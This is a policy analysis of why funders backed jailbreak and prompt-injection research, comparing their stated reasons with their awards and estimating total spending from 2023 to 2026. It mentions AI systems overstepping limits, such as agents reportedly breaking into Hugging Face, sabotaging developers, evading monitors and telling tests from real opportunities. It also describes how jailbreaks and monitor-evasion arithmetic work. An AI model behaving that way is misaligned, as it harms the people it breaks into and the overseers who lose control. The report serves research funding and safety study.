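Open Philanthropy justified jailbreak research mainly as alignment research, because jailbreaks show how well developers can train a model to follow rules. AI companies justified it mainly as misuse prevention. The British government gave both reasons and then set up a separate fund for misalignment. Nearly every funder also wanted more people to work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy's known direct grants mostly match its stated reason, although it also paid for prompt injection research that it ranked lower in its guide.

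### Three reasons to pay for a jailbreak

A jailbreak gets a model to break a rule its developer trained it to follow. A funder worried about misalignment can use jailbreaks to measure how well such training works, since developers rely on similar training to stop a model from pursuing goals of its own. A funder worried about misuse pays for jailbreak research so that developers can find and fix weaknesses that criminals could exploit. The research also suits funders who want to bring people into AI safety, because a student can attack a model with little more than an account, gets a clear result, and may go on to harder safety problems.

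The first two reasons can lead to opposite judgements of the same jailbreak. In 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities, and illustrated it with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have counted as a real gain for attackers. Today every security scanner detects the flaw, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would rate zero. Anthropic points out that the model does the same thing in both cases. The two jailbreaks are equally informative to a funder asking whether training instilled the rule.

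Most funders mixed their reasons, so it helps to decide in advance what counts as evidence for each.

| Reason | Wording that supports it | Eligibility rule that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Attacks reveal how well training instils rules | Applicants must study or improve the model itself, or failures that no attacker provoked |
| Misuse | Criminals or other bad actors could exploit the weakness | Applicants must study what an attacker would gain |
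| Field-building | The field needs more researchers | Newcomers can apply, or the money helps people start a career or laboratory |

A funding rule is better evidence than a mission statement, because a funder that enforces the rule has to turn researchers away, while any funder can say that its programme supports safety and public trust.

### The documents side by side

Nine documents explain programmes that could have paid for attack research.

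| Document | Alignment | Misuse | Field-building |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund launch, October 2023 | None stated | Dangerous capabilities and unreported vulnerabilities | Money for independent researchers |
| OpenAI's Superalignment grants, December 2023 | Main reason | None stated | No alignment experience needed |
| AI Safety Fund first round, April 2024 | Models "aligned with human values" | Tests of dangerous capabilities | Expanding the field is part of the fund's purpose |
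| Schmidt Sciences programme launch, February 2025 | AI might act against human values | Models should be harder to misuse | A global research community |
| Open Philanthropy's technical safety call, early 2025 | Main reason | Bioweapons, in one area of 21 | Newcomers welcome; start-up money for laboratories |
| Schmidt Sciences' call on reasoning models, March 2025 | Unsafe behaviour in misaligned models | Weapons research mostly excluded | A larger academic community |
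| UK Challenge Fund, March 2025 | Alignment and control are two of four priorities | Bad actors bypassing safeguards | Closer links with academia |
| UK Alignment Project, July 2025 | Main reason | Outside its stated aims | Advancing the field of alignment |
| Schmidt Sciences research agenda, 2026 | Main reason | Not among its three aims | Ideas from other disciplines |

Every funder mentioned field-building in some form. That reveals little about jailbreaks in particular, since the funders wanted more safety researchers of all kinds.

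### Open Philanthropy's guide

In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy told applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to its two motivations. These were keeping AI agents of roughly human ability under control and finding safety methods that would still work on far more capable systems. It acknowledged other risks but was especially interested in AI systems that accidentally develop goals that conflict with those of their developers and users. One reason for concern was that developers had so far failed to build models that reliably follow their safety rules, and jailbreaks are the most familiar evidence of that failure.

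Open Philanthropy made the same connection in its detailed guide, where it wrote that studying jailbreaks and unprovoked failures "sheds light on how well today's alignment techniques work". Its requirement for "competent" violations fits this reason. Someone trying to stop a terrorist would worry about any correct answer to a dangerous question, but Open Philanthropy wanted to see a model work towards a forbidden goal over time.

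It also preferred behaviour that developers had explicitly tried to forbid, because such failures show how effective developers are when they try. A funder focused on misuse would care just as much about dangers that a developer had forgotten to forbid, since criminals could exploit those too.

Open Philanthropy was most direct when it said it was "more interested in safety" than in security. It used "safety" to mean the violations that occur when nobody is trying to cause them, and "security" to mean whether an adversary can cause them. It suggested searching records of real use, excluding deliberate attacks, for inputs that make a model misbehave. It also suggested searching only for text to which a language model assigns a fairly high probability. That would rule out most adversarial suffixes, which tend to look like gibberish, even though criminals could use them.

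Some parts of the guide do give misuse reasons. Under robust unlearning, Open Philanthropy proposed removing a model's knowledge of virology so that it couldn't help more people build biological weapons. It required a test in which the attacker has the model's weights, partly because someone might steal them. But it also gave an alignment reason for robust unlearning, which is that a developer could make a model forget how AI companies monitor their systems, so that the monitoring would be harder to evade. Open Philanthropy also left robust unlearning off its list of favourites.

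Alternatives to adversarial training were a favourite research area of Open Philanthropy, and one suggested project was to make a model that never helps anyone build a bomb. The bomb is a convenient test case for a method that might later stop a model from sabotaging its developer, although the project resembles ordinary misuse prevention. It may also seem to conflict with Open Philanthropy's low interest in chatbots that answer one forbidden question. But bad instructions don't produce a working bomb, so a harmful answer requires competence, and Open Philanthropy cited an argument that robustness researchers should choose tasks with this property.

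A jailbreak researcher could also apply under the heading of model "psychology", the study of what drives a model's choices. Open Philanthropy listed *Jailbroken* and *Many-shot Jailbreaking* as examples of papers that would have qualified. It wanted to know why jailbreaks work better for some harmful requests than for others, and whether enough examples in a prompt can change any personality trait a model has, which are not mainly questions about preventing misuse.

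Open Philanthropy also deliberately tried to bring new researchers into the field. It encouraged people who had "barely thought about" the topics to apply, and said it had seen many researchers switch into safety and do good work. It offered start-up packages to new faculty and to people still looking for a faculty job, even if they thought they might go into industry instead. When it posted the guide on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, Open Philanthropy (2025) described it as a resource for technical people getting started, with about a hundred example projects.

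### The pooled fund and Schmidt Sciences

The AI companies and philanthropists behind the AI Safety Fund described its purpose broadly. In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum said the fund would expand AI safety research, enable independent and standardised evaluations, and attract "the brightest minds" to build models aligned with human values. The fund's rules didn't require applicants to study alignment, although the last of these aims sounds like it.

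The calls for proposals were more specific and mostly about misuse. In its cybersecurity call, the AI Safety Fund worried that language models could increase the number of capable attackers as well as defenders. It asked for studies comparing people who had AI help with people who had only the internet, other tools or an expert coach. Such studies measure how much a criminal would gain from AI help, and they could do so without examining why the model agreed to help.

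The fund's rules also gave some weight to field-building. Applicants had to explain how their project would promote equity and diversity in the research community. The fund was more cautious about newcomers than Open Philanthropy was. It judged a team's track record but would accept people without one if their project was especially promising, preferably with experienced advisers.

Schmidt Sciences presented its safety programme as both alignment and misuse prevention when it launched the programme in February 2025. It wanted language models to be less likely to "cause harm, make errors or be misused", and Eric Schmidt warned that AI systems might act against human values. The programme's leaders also spoke of building a research community and using academic expertise that had been going to waste.

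A month later, the foundation opened a call worth up to $500,000 per project for research on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Schmidt Sciences' *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025) describes adversarial robustness as an enduring problem worth studying, but excludes red teaming by humans. It also excludes research on chemical, biological and nuclear risks unless that research concerns this kind of reasoning. A funder mainly worried about criminals would probably want to fund both. The exclusions are only moderate evidence that misuse wasn't the foundation's main concern, though, because the call was narrow and also ruled out alignment theory that wasn't about reasoning models.

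Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) calls misalignment a "unifying lens". Much like Open Philanthropy's guide, it treats adversarial inputs as a way to expose a gap between a model's behavior and its goals, since training may teach a model to behave well on familiar requests without changing the goals it has learned. The foundation wants methods that change what models learn, "not merely what they say".

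### Britain's separate funds

The UK AI Security Institute separated misuse prevention from alignment more sharply. For its Challenge Fund, it cited bad actors who try to bypass safeguards and exploit advanced capabilities. Alignment and control were separate priorities, so a jailbreak proposal would normally have belonged under safeguards, which the institute still defined in 2026 by how well they prevent misuse.

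When it announced the fund, the UK government also gave an economic reason that had little to do with alignment or misuse. It said safer AI would raise public confidence, which would lead more businesses to adopt the technology and help the economy grow.

The Alignment Project has a narrower purpose. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* limits it to reducing risks from misaligned systems, and the institute told applicants that the coalition behind the project wanted to advance the field of alignment.

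### The company programmes

OpenAI's 2023 grants are the main exception among company programmes. OpenAI justified the work as alignment, listing adversarial robustness among ways to align superhuman AI. It did not require applicants to have experience in alignment and said it was "especially excited to bring new people into the field".

Companies usually gave misuse reasons when they paid for jailbreaks directly. Anthropic's 2024 bounty asked for ways to extract answers about subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. In 2026 Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for reporting jailbreaks that unlock hacking help from Claude Fable 5. Its draft scale rates a jailbreak by what an attacker would gain from it. Anthropic doesn't try to prevent tricks that only reveal Claude's system prompts, because it publishes them.

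Officials from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI endorsed the Frontier Model Forum's similar framework, which is meant to help companies fix the most dangerous jailbreaks first. That is a sensible goal for a business with limited staff, but a revealing failure with no criminal use would get a low rating.

### Whether the awards matched the reasons

Most of the $666,000 in attack grants identified earlier fits Open Philanthropy's stated reasons. About 62% went to two projects on latent adversarial training, a method favoured in the guide because it changes the model itself. Another 15% went to field-building through the Berkeley bootcamp. The benchmark of agents that attack published defences received 20%, and only 3% went to generating prompt injections.

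That last grant, to ETH Zurich, departs most clearly from the guide. Good Ventures places it under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence" and gives no further reason. The guide disfavoured most prompt injection research but didn't exclude it. An agent that carries out an attacker's plan over several steps can meet the guide's requirement for competence, which Open Philanthropy compared with the way AgentDojo measures successful prompt injections.

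The money that FAR.AI passed on may change this conclusion, since the amounts are unknown. Two of the project titles in *Grantmaking* suggest alignment more strongly than the work does. Ashwinee Panda's defence against jailbreaks and harmful retraining is called "Securing Alignment". Florian Tramèr's project, which includes prompt injection and model theft, is called "Failure Modes in Superhuman Systems". The researchers may have chosen these titles because they believe these problems are connected to alignment, because they know which words appeal to safety funders, or both.

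A group with general support can give its own reasons for its research. FAR.AI, which received most of its known funding from Open Philanthropy, tested four leading models in 2026 with the same set of attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest models and none against the two strongest. It frames the results around chemical, biological, nuclear, explosive and hacking threats. Open Philanthropy, though concerned mainly with misalignment, had helped fund a group that also did prominent work on misuse.

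The AI Safety Fund's awards fit its stated aim of preventing misuse better than its language about human values. Most of the second-round projects concerned biological risks, hacking or other dangerous abilities, though Apollo Research received funding for work on detecting scheming. Schmidt Sciences' first grants included work on adversarial attacks against agents, which fits the mixture of reasons it gave at the time.

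### The case for one robustness problem

In its guide, Open Philanthropy argued that alignment and misuse prevention share a problem: researchers had failed to make models consistently follow rules such as "never help users make a bomb" and "never deliberately sabotage your developer." If training can't make models follow the first rule in every situation, there is little reason to trust it to make them follow the second.

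The argument is strongest for rare failures. Suppose a model breaks a rule on one input in a million. A tester who tries 10,000 ordinary inputs has a 99% chance of seeing no failure. If the model answers 100 million requests a day after release, it will break the rule about 100 times daily. Someone searching for bad inputs has a better chance of finding one before release, whether the rule concerns bombs or sabotage. Open Philanthropy considered this adversarial testing necessary to make catastrophic failures unlikely.

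Researchers also use some of the same methods for alignment and misuse prevention. Latent adversarial training can make a model harder to jailbreak, and Open Philanthropy credited papers on the method with progress against backdoors, which researchers plant to imitate a misaligned model. The British AI Security Institute's red team has separate groups for misuse, alignment and control. According to the institute's *Expression of Interest*, the groups share tools and findings, and many of the team's most influential projects use expertise from all three. The control researchers borrow techniques from adversarial machine learning to find weaknesses in the systems that supervise AI. *Safeguards in 2025+* (Davies, 2025) also argues that tests of misuse safeguards are relevant to control and alignment.

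Prompt injection makes the boundary between misalignment and misuse even less clear. An attacker who hijacks an agent can give it a harmful goal that neither its developer nor its user wanted, and the result may look much like misalignment to someone monitoring the agent.

### The case for different research

The AI Security Institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* explains that safeguards against misuse may fail against a misaligned AI because they aren't designed to resist a model that is trying to get round them. A filter for questions about nerve agents, for example, isn't designed to detect a model secretly adding a flaw to the software it writes. Developers can also limit misuse by checking customers' identities or giving only trusted users access to dangerous abilities, but neither measure stops a misaligned model that is already working inside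 the company.

A monitor's value also depends on how many attempts it has to stop. Suppose it catches nine out of ten harmful actions. A misaligned model that gets no second attempt after being caught would succeed 10% of the time. A human who can make 25 independent attempts without losing access would succeed at least once 93% of the time. The monitor would therefore be quite valuable against the model but nearly useless against that person.

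If a capable model can choose when to misbehave, this example overstates how well the monitor would work. Open Philanthropy warned that oversight might fail once AI systems can distinguish tests from real opportunities, or cooperate without anyone noticing. People looking for jailbreaks don't usually have that inside knowledge of the monitoring, so stopping them is poor practice for catching such a model.

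A model may answer a disguised request because it doesn't recognise the danger, so a successful jailbreak doesn't necessarily show that the model has a harmful goal. Open Philanthropy tried to exclude such failures of understanding with its demand for competence.

Both arguments are partly right, but they apply best to different kinds of work. A jailbreak is good evidence that training has failed to make a model follow a rule reliably, but weak evidence about whether the model will seek power or deceive its developer. Defences that change the model could plausibly help with both misuse and misalignment, while outside filters built to stop criminals will help much less with misalignment. If the two strongest models in FAR.AI's results resisted every attack because of better filters, their underlying training may be no better than that of the other two.

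Researchers could test the connection by training a model to resist jailbreaks and then measuring whether it also misbehaves less when nobody is trying to make it misbehave. Backdoor experiments come close, but the researchers plant the bad behaviour themselves, so it may be easier to remove than a goal the model developed on its own.

### How the reasons changed

Open Philanthropy excluded jailbreak tests from its 2023 call for benchmark proposals, but by 2025 it had explained in detail why jailbreaks mattered for alignment. The explanation clarified its position more than it changed it, because Open Philanthropy had already justified its early gift to Stanford by saying that models needed to behave well in the worst case.

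Schmidt Sciences shifted further towards alignment, from giving a mixture of reasons in early 2025 to organising its 2026 agenda around misalignment. Some of that difference may come from the intended readers, since the 2025 document was a press release and the 2026 agenda was written for researchers. Britain continued to justify the work as both misuse prevention and alignment, and gave misalignment its own, much larger fund.

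The companies put more emphasis on misuse as their models became better at hacking. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks, and that a universal jailbreak got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. An alleged jailbreak with a narrower effect had also led the US government to intervene. Companies could treat most jailbreaks as an embarrassment in 2023, but by 2026 they needed a way to tell officials which ones were dangerous.

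Events in 2026 also strengthened the case for studying failures that no attacker provokes. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a customer using a clever prompt to make them do it. A scale that rates jailbreaks by their value to criminals would not have measured that danger, but Open Philanthropy had asked researchers a year earlier to look for agents that competently pursue goals their developers had tried to forbid.

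## How much was spent in total?

Funders spent roughly $46 million between 2023 and 2026 on attack research by people outside AI companies and government testing institutes. Adding in-house red teams raises the middle estimate to about $366 million, and adding venture-backed security companies raises it to about $398 million. That last total could be anywhere from $75 million to $1.9 billion, mainly because AI developers don't publish what they spend on attacking their own models.

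### Published figures

Nobody appears to have published a total for attack research on language models. The closest figure covers sales of red-teaming services rather than research spending. *What is the latest update in the AI safety market?*, from New Market Pitch, which sells market reports, puts those sales at $1.36 billion in 2024, up 29% in a year. That is hard to reconcile with the revenue of individual companies. HiddenLayer apparently had revenue of less than $10 million a year as late as 2025, and it would take more than 136 companies of that size to reach $1.36 billion. The figure probably includes a lot of ordinary security testing.

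Estimates for AI safety as a whole are better than those for jailbreak and red-teaming research alone. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a 2023 post, cites spending of about $9 million in 2017 and $40 million in 2019. It also estimates that companies, universities and individual donors contributed about $45 million in 2023, on top of what the main philanthropic funds gave.

The rows in the November 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* add up to $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. This edition raises Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure slightly, to $409 million, and lowers Longview Philanthropy's expected 2026 giving from $350 million to $200 million. Some rows overlap, and the totals include policy work, training and events as well as research.

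### Rules for counting

The estimate covers 2023 through 2026 and uses funders' own plans for late 2026. It counts awards because few funders publish what they have paid out. For general support, it counts only the months before 2027. According to Longterm Wiki, FAR.AI's $28,675,000 grant from September 2025 lasts three years, so the estimate includes 16 of its 36 months, or $12.7 million.

Research on defences against attack counts too, as it did in the earlier total for Open Philanthropy. The exchange rates are $1.30 to the pound, $1.10 to the euro and 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar.

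Each dollar counts only once, under the programme that chose the researcher.

| Money | Where it could appear twice | Where it counts here |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's $12 million for regrants | Its own grants and FAR.AI's | FAR.AI's regrants |
| Gifts from Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn to the AI Safety Fund | The donors' giving and the fund's awards | AI Safety Fund |
| OpenAI's £5.6 million ($7.3 million) for the Alignment Project | OpenAI's giving and British grants | British grants |
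| Open Philanthropy's general support for the Center for AI Safety | Its grants and the value of the computing cluster | Computing |
| Open Philanthropy's $5 million towards the National Science Foundation's $20 million safety programme | Both funders' totals | University groups |

Adding the sum from a recipient's announcement to the funders' own totals can also count the same money twice. This would happen to nearly all of the sum in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

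### How much depends on the share

The total depends heavily on what counts as attack research. For example, Open Philanthropy planned to spend $40 million across 21 areas in its 2025 call for technical safety research. If it had split the money evenly, the jailbreak area alone would have received $1.9 million, and all five adversarial areas together would have received $9.5 million.

Real awards are a better guide where the amounts are known, though only three fit the cluster's subjects:

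- Longterm Wiki's *Carnegie Mellon University — Robust AI Unlearning Techniques* records $584,108 over two years for Virginia Smith and Steven Wu to develop ways of erasing knowledge from a model.
- The University of Oxford received $371,000 for Li and Gal's work on latent adversarial training.
- The University of Waterloo announced $58,100 for research on backdoors.

The three awards total just over $1 million. Even if all three came from the call, they would be only 11% of the cluster's even share. Open Philanthropy may have spent much less than an even share on these areas, or most of the awards may be missing from this list. At least two relevant awards have no published amount: Oxford's project on hidden attacks in images and Ohio State's on agents that misbehave without an attacker.

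The middle estimate counts the jailbreak area in full and half of each of the other four, since some projects in those areas are about misaligned models and involve no outside attacker. That comes to $5.7 million, including the three known awards. Grants from outside the call add $465,000. They include $170,000 for Xiangyu Zhang at Purdue to make language models more robust to attack, but Open Philanthropy's *Purdue University Language Model Research* gives no date for this grant, so the low estimate leaves it out. The low estimate also excludes the unlearning award, and it counts only awards with known amounts instead of assuming an even split.

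### Philanthropic money

The last three columns are in millions of dollars. The shares are for the low, middle and high estimates, in that order.

| Money | Sum | Share counted | Reason for the share | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 call and other attack grants from Coefficient Giving | $40.5m | 2%, 15%, 25% | Known awards; part of the adversarial cluster; all of it | 0.7 | 6.2 | 10.0 |
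| FAR.AI's regrants | $12m | 10%, 38%, 75% | Three of four named projects concern attacks, but the amounts are unknown | 1.2 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| General support for FAR.AI and Palisade | $14.6m | 8%, 20%, 50% | Robustness is one of several subjects | 1.2 | 2.9 | 7.3 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | 7%, 15%, 25% | Two of 27 projects are clearly attack research | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Foresight Institute | $5m | 0%, 8%, 25% | Red teaming is one part of one area in four | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
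| Other philanthropic giving, 2025–26 | $2.0bn | 0%, 0.4%, 1% | Share in a sample of grants | 0.0 | 8.0 | 20.0 |
| **Total** | | | | **3.8** | **23.5** | **50.1** |

FAR.AI's regrants are the easiest of these lines to determine, because one organisation knows how much it awarded and to whom. If FAR.AI had divided the whole $12 million in the same proportion as the projects named in *Grantmaking*, attack research would have received $9 million. The middle estimate assumes FAR.AI has awarded half of the $12 million.

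FAR.AI said its 2025 funding would pay for technical research, a governance division, fellowships and field-building, and that the technical research would include robustness, deception and formal safety cases. Dividing its general support evenly among the four areas, and then the technical research share among the three subjects, gives robustness a twelfth. This is the low estimate, since FAR.AI is better known for robustness than for the other subjects.

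The Foresight Institute's annual pool was $4.5 million to $5.5 million, according to *Request for Proposals, AI Safety Grant*. The estimate includes one year of this funding. Security was one of four funding areas, and it covered three listed topics: automated red teaming, formal verification and cryptographic tools. An even split across areas and then topics again gives automated red teaming a twelfth of the pool.

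The largest line in the table has the least evidence behind it. It is based on the bulletin's totals for 2025 and 2026, minus the programmes already counted and the most obvious overlaps. It leaves out the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by November 2026.

A batch of Open Philanthropy grants from early 2025 gives a rough idea of the share of funding that went to work on attacks. The 24 awards with published amounts totalled $27.9 million. Only the Berkeley red-teaming bootcamp and the prizes for a hackathon had much to do with attacks, and they came to $120,000, or 0.4% of the total. By comparison, one award to Oxford for AI governance was $5.4 million.

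Twenty-four awards are a small sample, and Coefficient Giving has changed a good deal since then. If another 1% of the $2 billion went to this research, it would add $20 million and nearly double the philanthropic estimate. The years before 2025 affect the estimate less. In 2024, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building, and 0.4% of that is about $700,000.

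### Other outside research

| Money | Sum | Share counted | Reason for the share | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, second round | $5m | 9%, 18%, 27% | One, two or three of 11 projects | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| AI developers' grants, credits, fellowships and bounties | At least $11m | Mostly guesses | Robustness was a minor topic in OpenAI's grants | 0.1 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
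| Contests | $4.5m | 96%, 100%, 100% | Attacks and defences both count; some contests also tested hacking | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| British government grants | $46.8m | 0%, 8%, 19% | Few projects have a clear link to attacks | 0.0 | 3.6 | 8.8 |
| Canadian and European Union programmes | $10m | 1%, 10%, 25% | Broad AI safety research | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| University groups using other public grants | Unknown | 5, 20 or 60 groups | Grant titles rarely mention jailbreaks | 2.3 | 9.1 | 27.4 |
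| Center for AI Safety cluster | $3.6m, $8m, $15.5m | 10%, 25%, 25% | Attack papers among its published examples | 0.4 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| **Total** | | | | **7.7** | **22.6** | **54.0** |

The contest line is the most reliable because organisers advertise their prizes. Known prizes for attack contests total about $1.3 million, and Amazon's grants and prizes for its university teams add $3.2 million. The Amazon figure includes all the money for defending teams, although they also worked on writing secure code. The low estimate leaves out contests that tested hacking as well as safeguards. This line excludes the cost of contest staff and model queries.

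The Alignment Project accounts for £27 million of the British money. The AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60. A project on control could include a lot of attack work without mentioning it in the title. The middle estimate includes 5% of the Alignment Project's money, a quarter of the Challenge Fund's, and one Oxford project from the Systemic Safety Grants.

*A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme awarded C$2.4 million (about US$1.7 million) in 2025. At least one of the programme's projects studied jailbreaks. The European Union's ELSA network makes up the rest of this line.

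University groups' spending from general government awards is the largest item here, and it cannot be totalled from a list of programmes. The estimate is a guessed number of groups multiplied by $114,000 a year, the cost of two graduate students at Santa Cruz if that grant covered one year. Twenty groups over four years would cost $9.1 million.

Total spending is hard to estimate without some guessing. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimated the value of universities' entire contribution to AI safety at between $220,000 and $64 million a year. Much of the gap depended on whether to include researchers outside the effective altruism community.

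The cluster's value covers February 2023 to August 2025, after which the Center for AI Safety admitted few new outside users. Its low, middle and high totals come from the corresponding yearly values estimated earlier, which assume different processor prices and levels of use.

### A check against the number of papers

The number of papers gives another estimate of spending on outside research. Vassilev's search found more than 11,354 papers on all kinds of adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024, or about 264 a month. At that rate, researchers would write about 12,700 in four years. If a tenth of those were about attacks on language models and each cost as much as the two-student paper ($64,181), that tenth would cost about $81 million in total.

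That is nearly twice the middle estimate for outside research. Some of the difference comes from papers by company staff and by researchers in countries such as China, whose funding the estimate doesn't cover. But the check suggests that the middle estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. Attack research became more popular after 2022, so its share of the papers may well be more than a tenth.

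### In-house teams and security companies

| Money | Sum | Share counted | Reason for the share | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, three years | $246m | 2.5%, 5%, 15% | Safeguards are one of many subjects | 6.1 | 12.3 | 36.9 |
| US testing centre, three years | $30m | 10%, 25%, 50% | It also tests dangerous abilities and writes guidelines | 3.0 | 7.5 | 15.0 |
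| AI developers' own staff, four years | Unknown | 20, 75 or 200 people | No developer publishes a figure | 48.0 | 300.0 | 1,600.0 |
| Venture-backed security companies | $455m to $1.3bn | 1.5%, 2.5%, 11% | Most of the money goes elsewhere or is still unspent | 6.8 | 31.9 | 143.4 |

The British line assumes that the institute had its 2025/26 budget of £66 million in each year from 2024 to 2026, minus £9 million for its two smaller grant programmes. The government has not said how much of its Alignment Project contribution came from the same budget, so a little money may still be counted twice. At $250,000 per person, 5% of one year's budget would pay for about 17 people, excluding computing costs. The American line likewise applies the centre's $10 million maximum for 2026 to all three years.

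AI developers' spending on their own staff accounts for three-quarters of the broadest middle estimate. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimated the value of company research by multiplying the number of safety researchers by their typical salary, then roughly doubling the result to cover benefits, offices and computing. It assumed that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the London start-up Conjecture had between 25 and 95 safety researchers in total. Its central estimate for all their safety work was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

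The same method works for attack research, but the inputs are guesses. The low estimate uses an average of 20 people across all developers, each costing $600,000 a year, which was the post's figure for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023. The middle estimate uses 75 people at $1 million each. The high estimate uses 200 people at $2 million each. That cost per person is possible, since Coefficient Giving says safety staff at big AI companies can earn millions of dollars a year.

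The middle estimate is $75 million a year, more than twice what the 2023 post estimated for all safety work at its four companies. The field has grown since then. Anthropic had 164 employees when the post appeared, and its calculation left out Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Still, the total would be $140 million lower if developers averaged 40 attack researchers instead of 75.

The estimate for security companies starts with the money investors put in. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (2026) reports about $369 million in 2024 and $626 million in 2025. Adding the 2026 rounds of Gray Swan, Alice and HiddenLayer brings the total to about $1.3 billion. The middle estimate assumes that the companies have spent half of this money, that a fifth of that spending went on research, and that a quarter of the research concerned attacks. That comes to 2.5% of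 the total, or $31.9 million.

New Market Pitch's *All the fundraising deals in the AI safety market* (2026) counts 33 deals between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and includes governance software as well as red teaming. Five companies raised more than half of the $817 million. The low estimate therefore uses only the six companies whose funding histories appeared earlier. They have raised about $455 million, excluding the money Alice raised under its old name. The low estimate also assumes that they have spent less of the money and put a smaller share of it into research.

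The estimates exclude several recent promises because little of the money could have reached researchers by the end of 2026. In October, NVIDIA promised computing worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. If a tenth of that supported attack research, it would add $5 million a year, nearly half the annual average for all outside research in the middle estimate. The estimates also exclude Anthropic's expected $1 billion for its work with Accenture for the same reason.

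### The combined estimate

| What the total includes | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside research | $12 million | $46 million | $104 million |
| Outside research and in-house teams | $69 million | $366 million | $1.76 billion |
| All of these and security companies | $75 million | $398 million | $1.90 billion |

The lowest and highest totals assume that every guess is wrong in the same direction, which is unlikely. The true figures are probably closer to the middle, but the middle is also based on guesses and should be rounded to one significant digit.

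Safety philanthropy's share of the spending depends heavily on which research is counted. On the middle estimates, philanthropic programmes supplied about 51% of the money for outside research but only about 6% of the broadest total. The claim that safety donors paid for most jailbreak research could therefore be true only of outside research.

### What would narrow the range

Uncertainty about how much developers spend on their own staff explains 85% of the gap between the lowest and highest totals. If developers confirmed the middle figure of $300 million, the broadest total would lie between about $327 million and $599 million. To do so, they would only need to publish how many full-time staff work on attacking models and how much they spend on those staff, including computing. Publishing these numbers would not help criminals, though it might embarrass a company with a small team.

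The biggest unknown in outside research is how much university groups spend from general public grants. Universities could ask researchers to estimate what part of each grant went to attacks on language models. Researchers already name their funders in many papers, so adding a rough share of the cost would not be much more work.

Coefficient Giving could improve the philanthropic estimate most by sorting its awards into the 21 areas of its call. FAR.AI could publish the size of each regrant, and the British institute could name the Challenge Fund's winners. The funders must already have this information in their records.

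Better grant databases would also help. In September 2026, the bulletin's compiler saw the 2025 total for one Coefficient Giving fund fall from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks, apparently because the foundation had changed dates or categories. The foundation's $160 million grant to Resolution, its largest for AI safety, wasn't in the public database. Even the amount of a single award can be uncertain. Good Ventures lists Palisade's 2025 general support at $1,843,463, $280,000 less than Longterm Wiki does.
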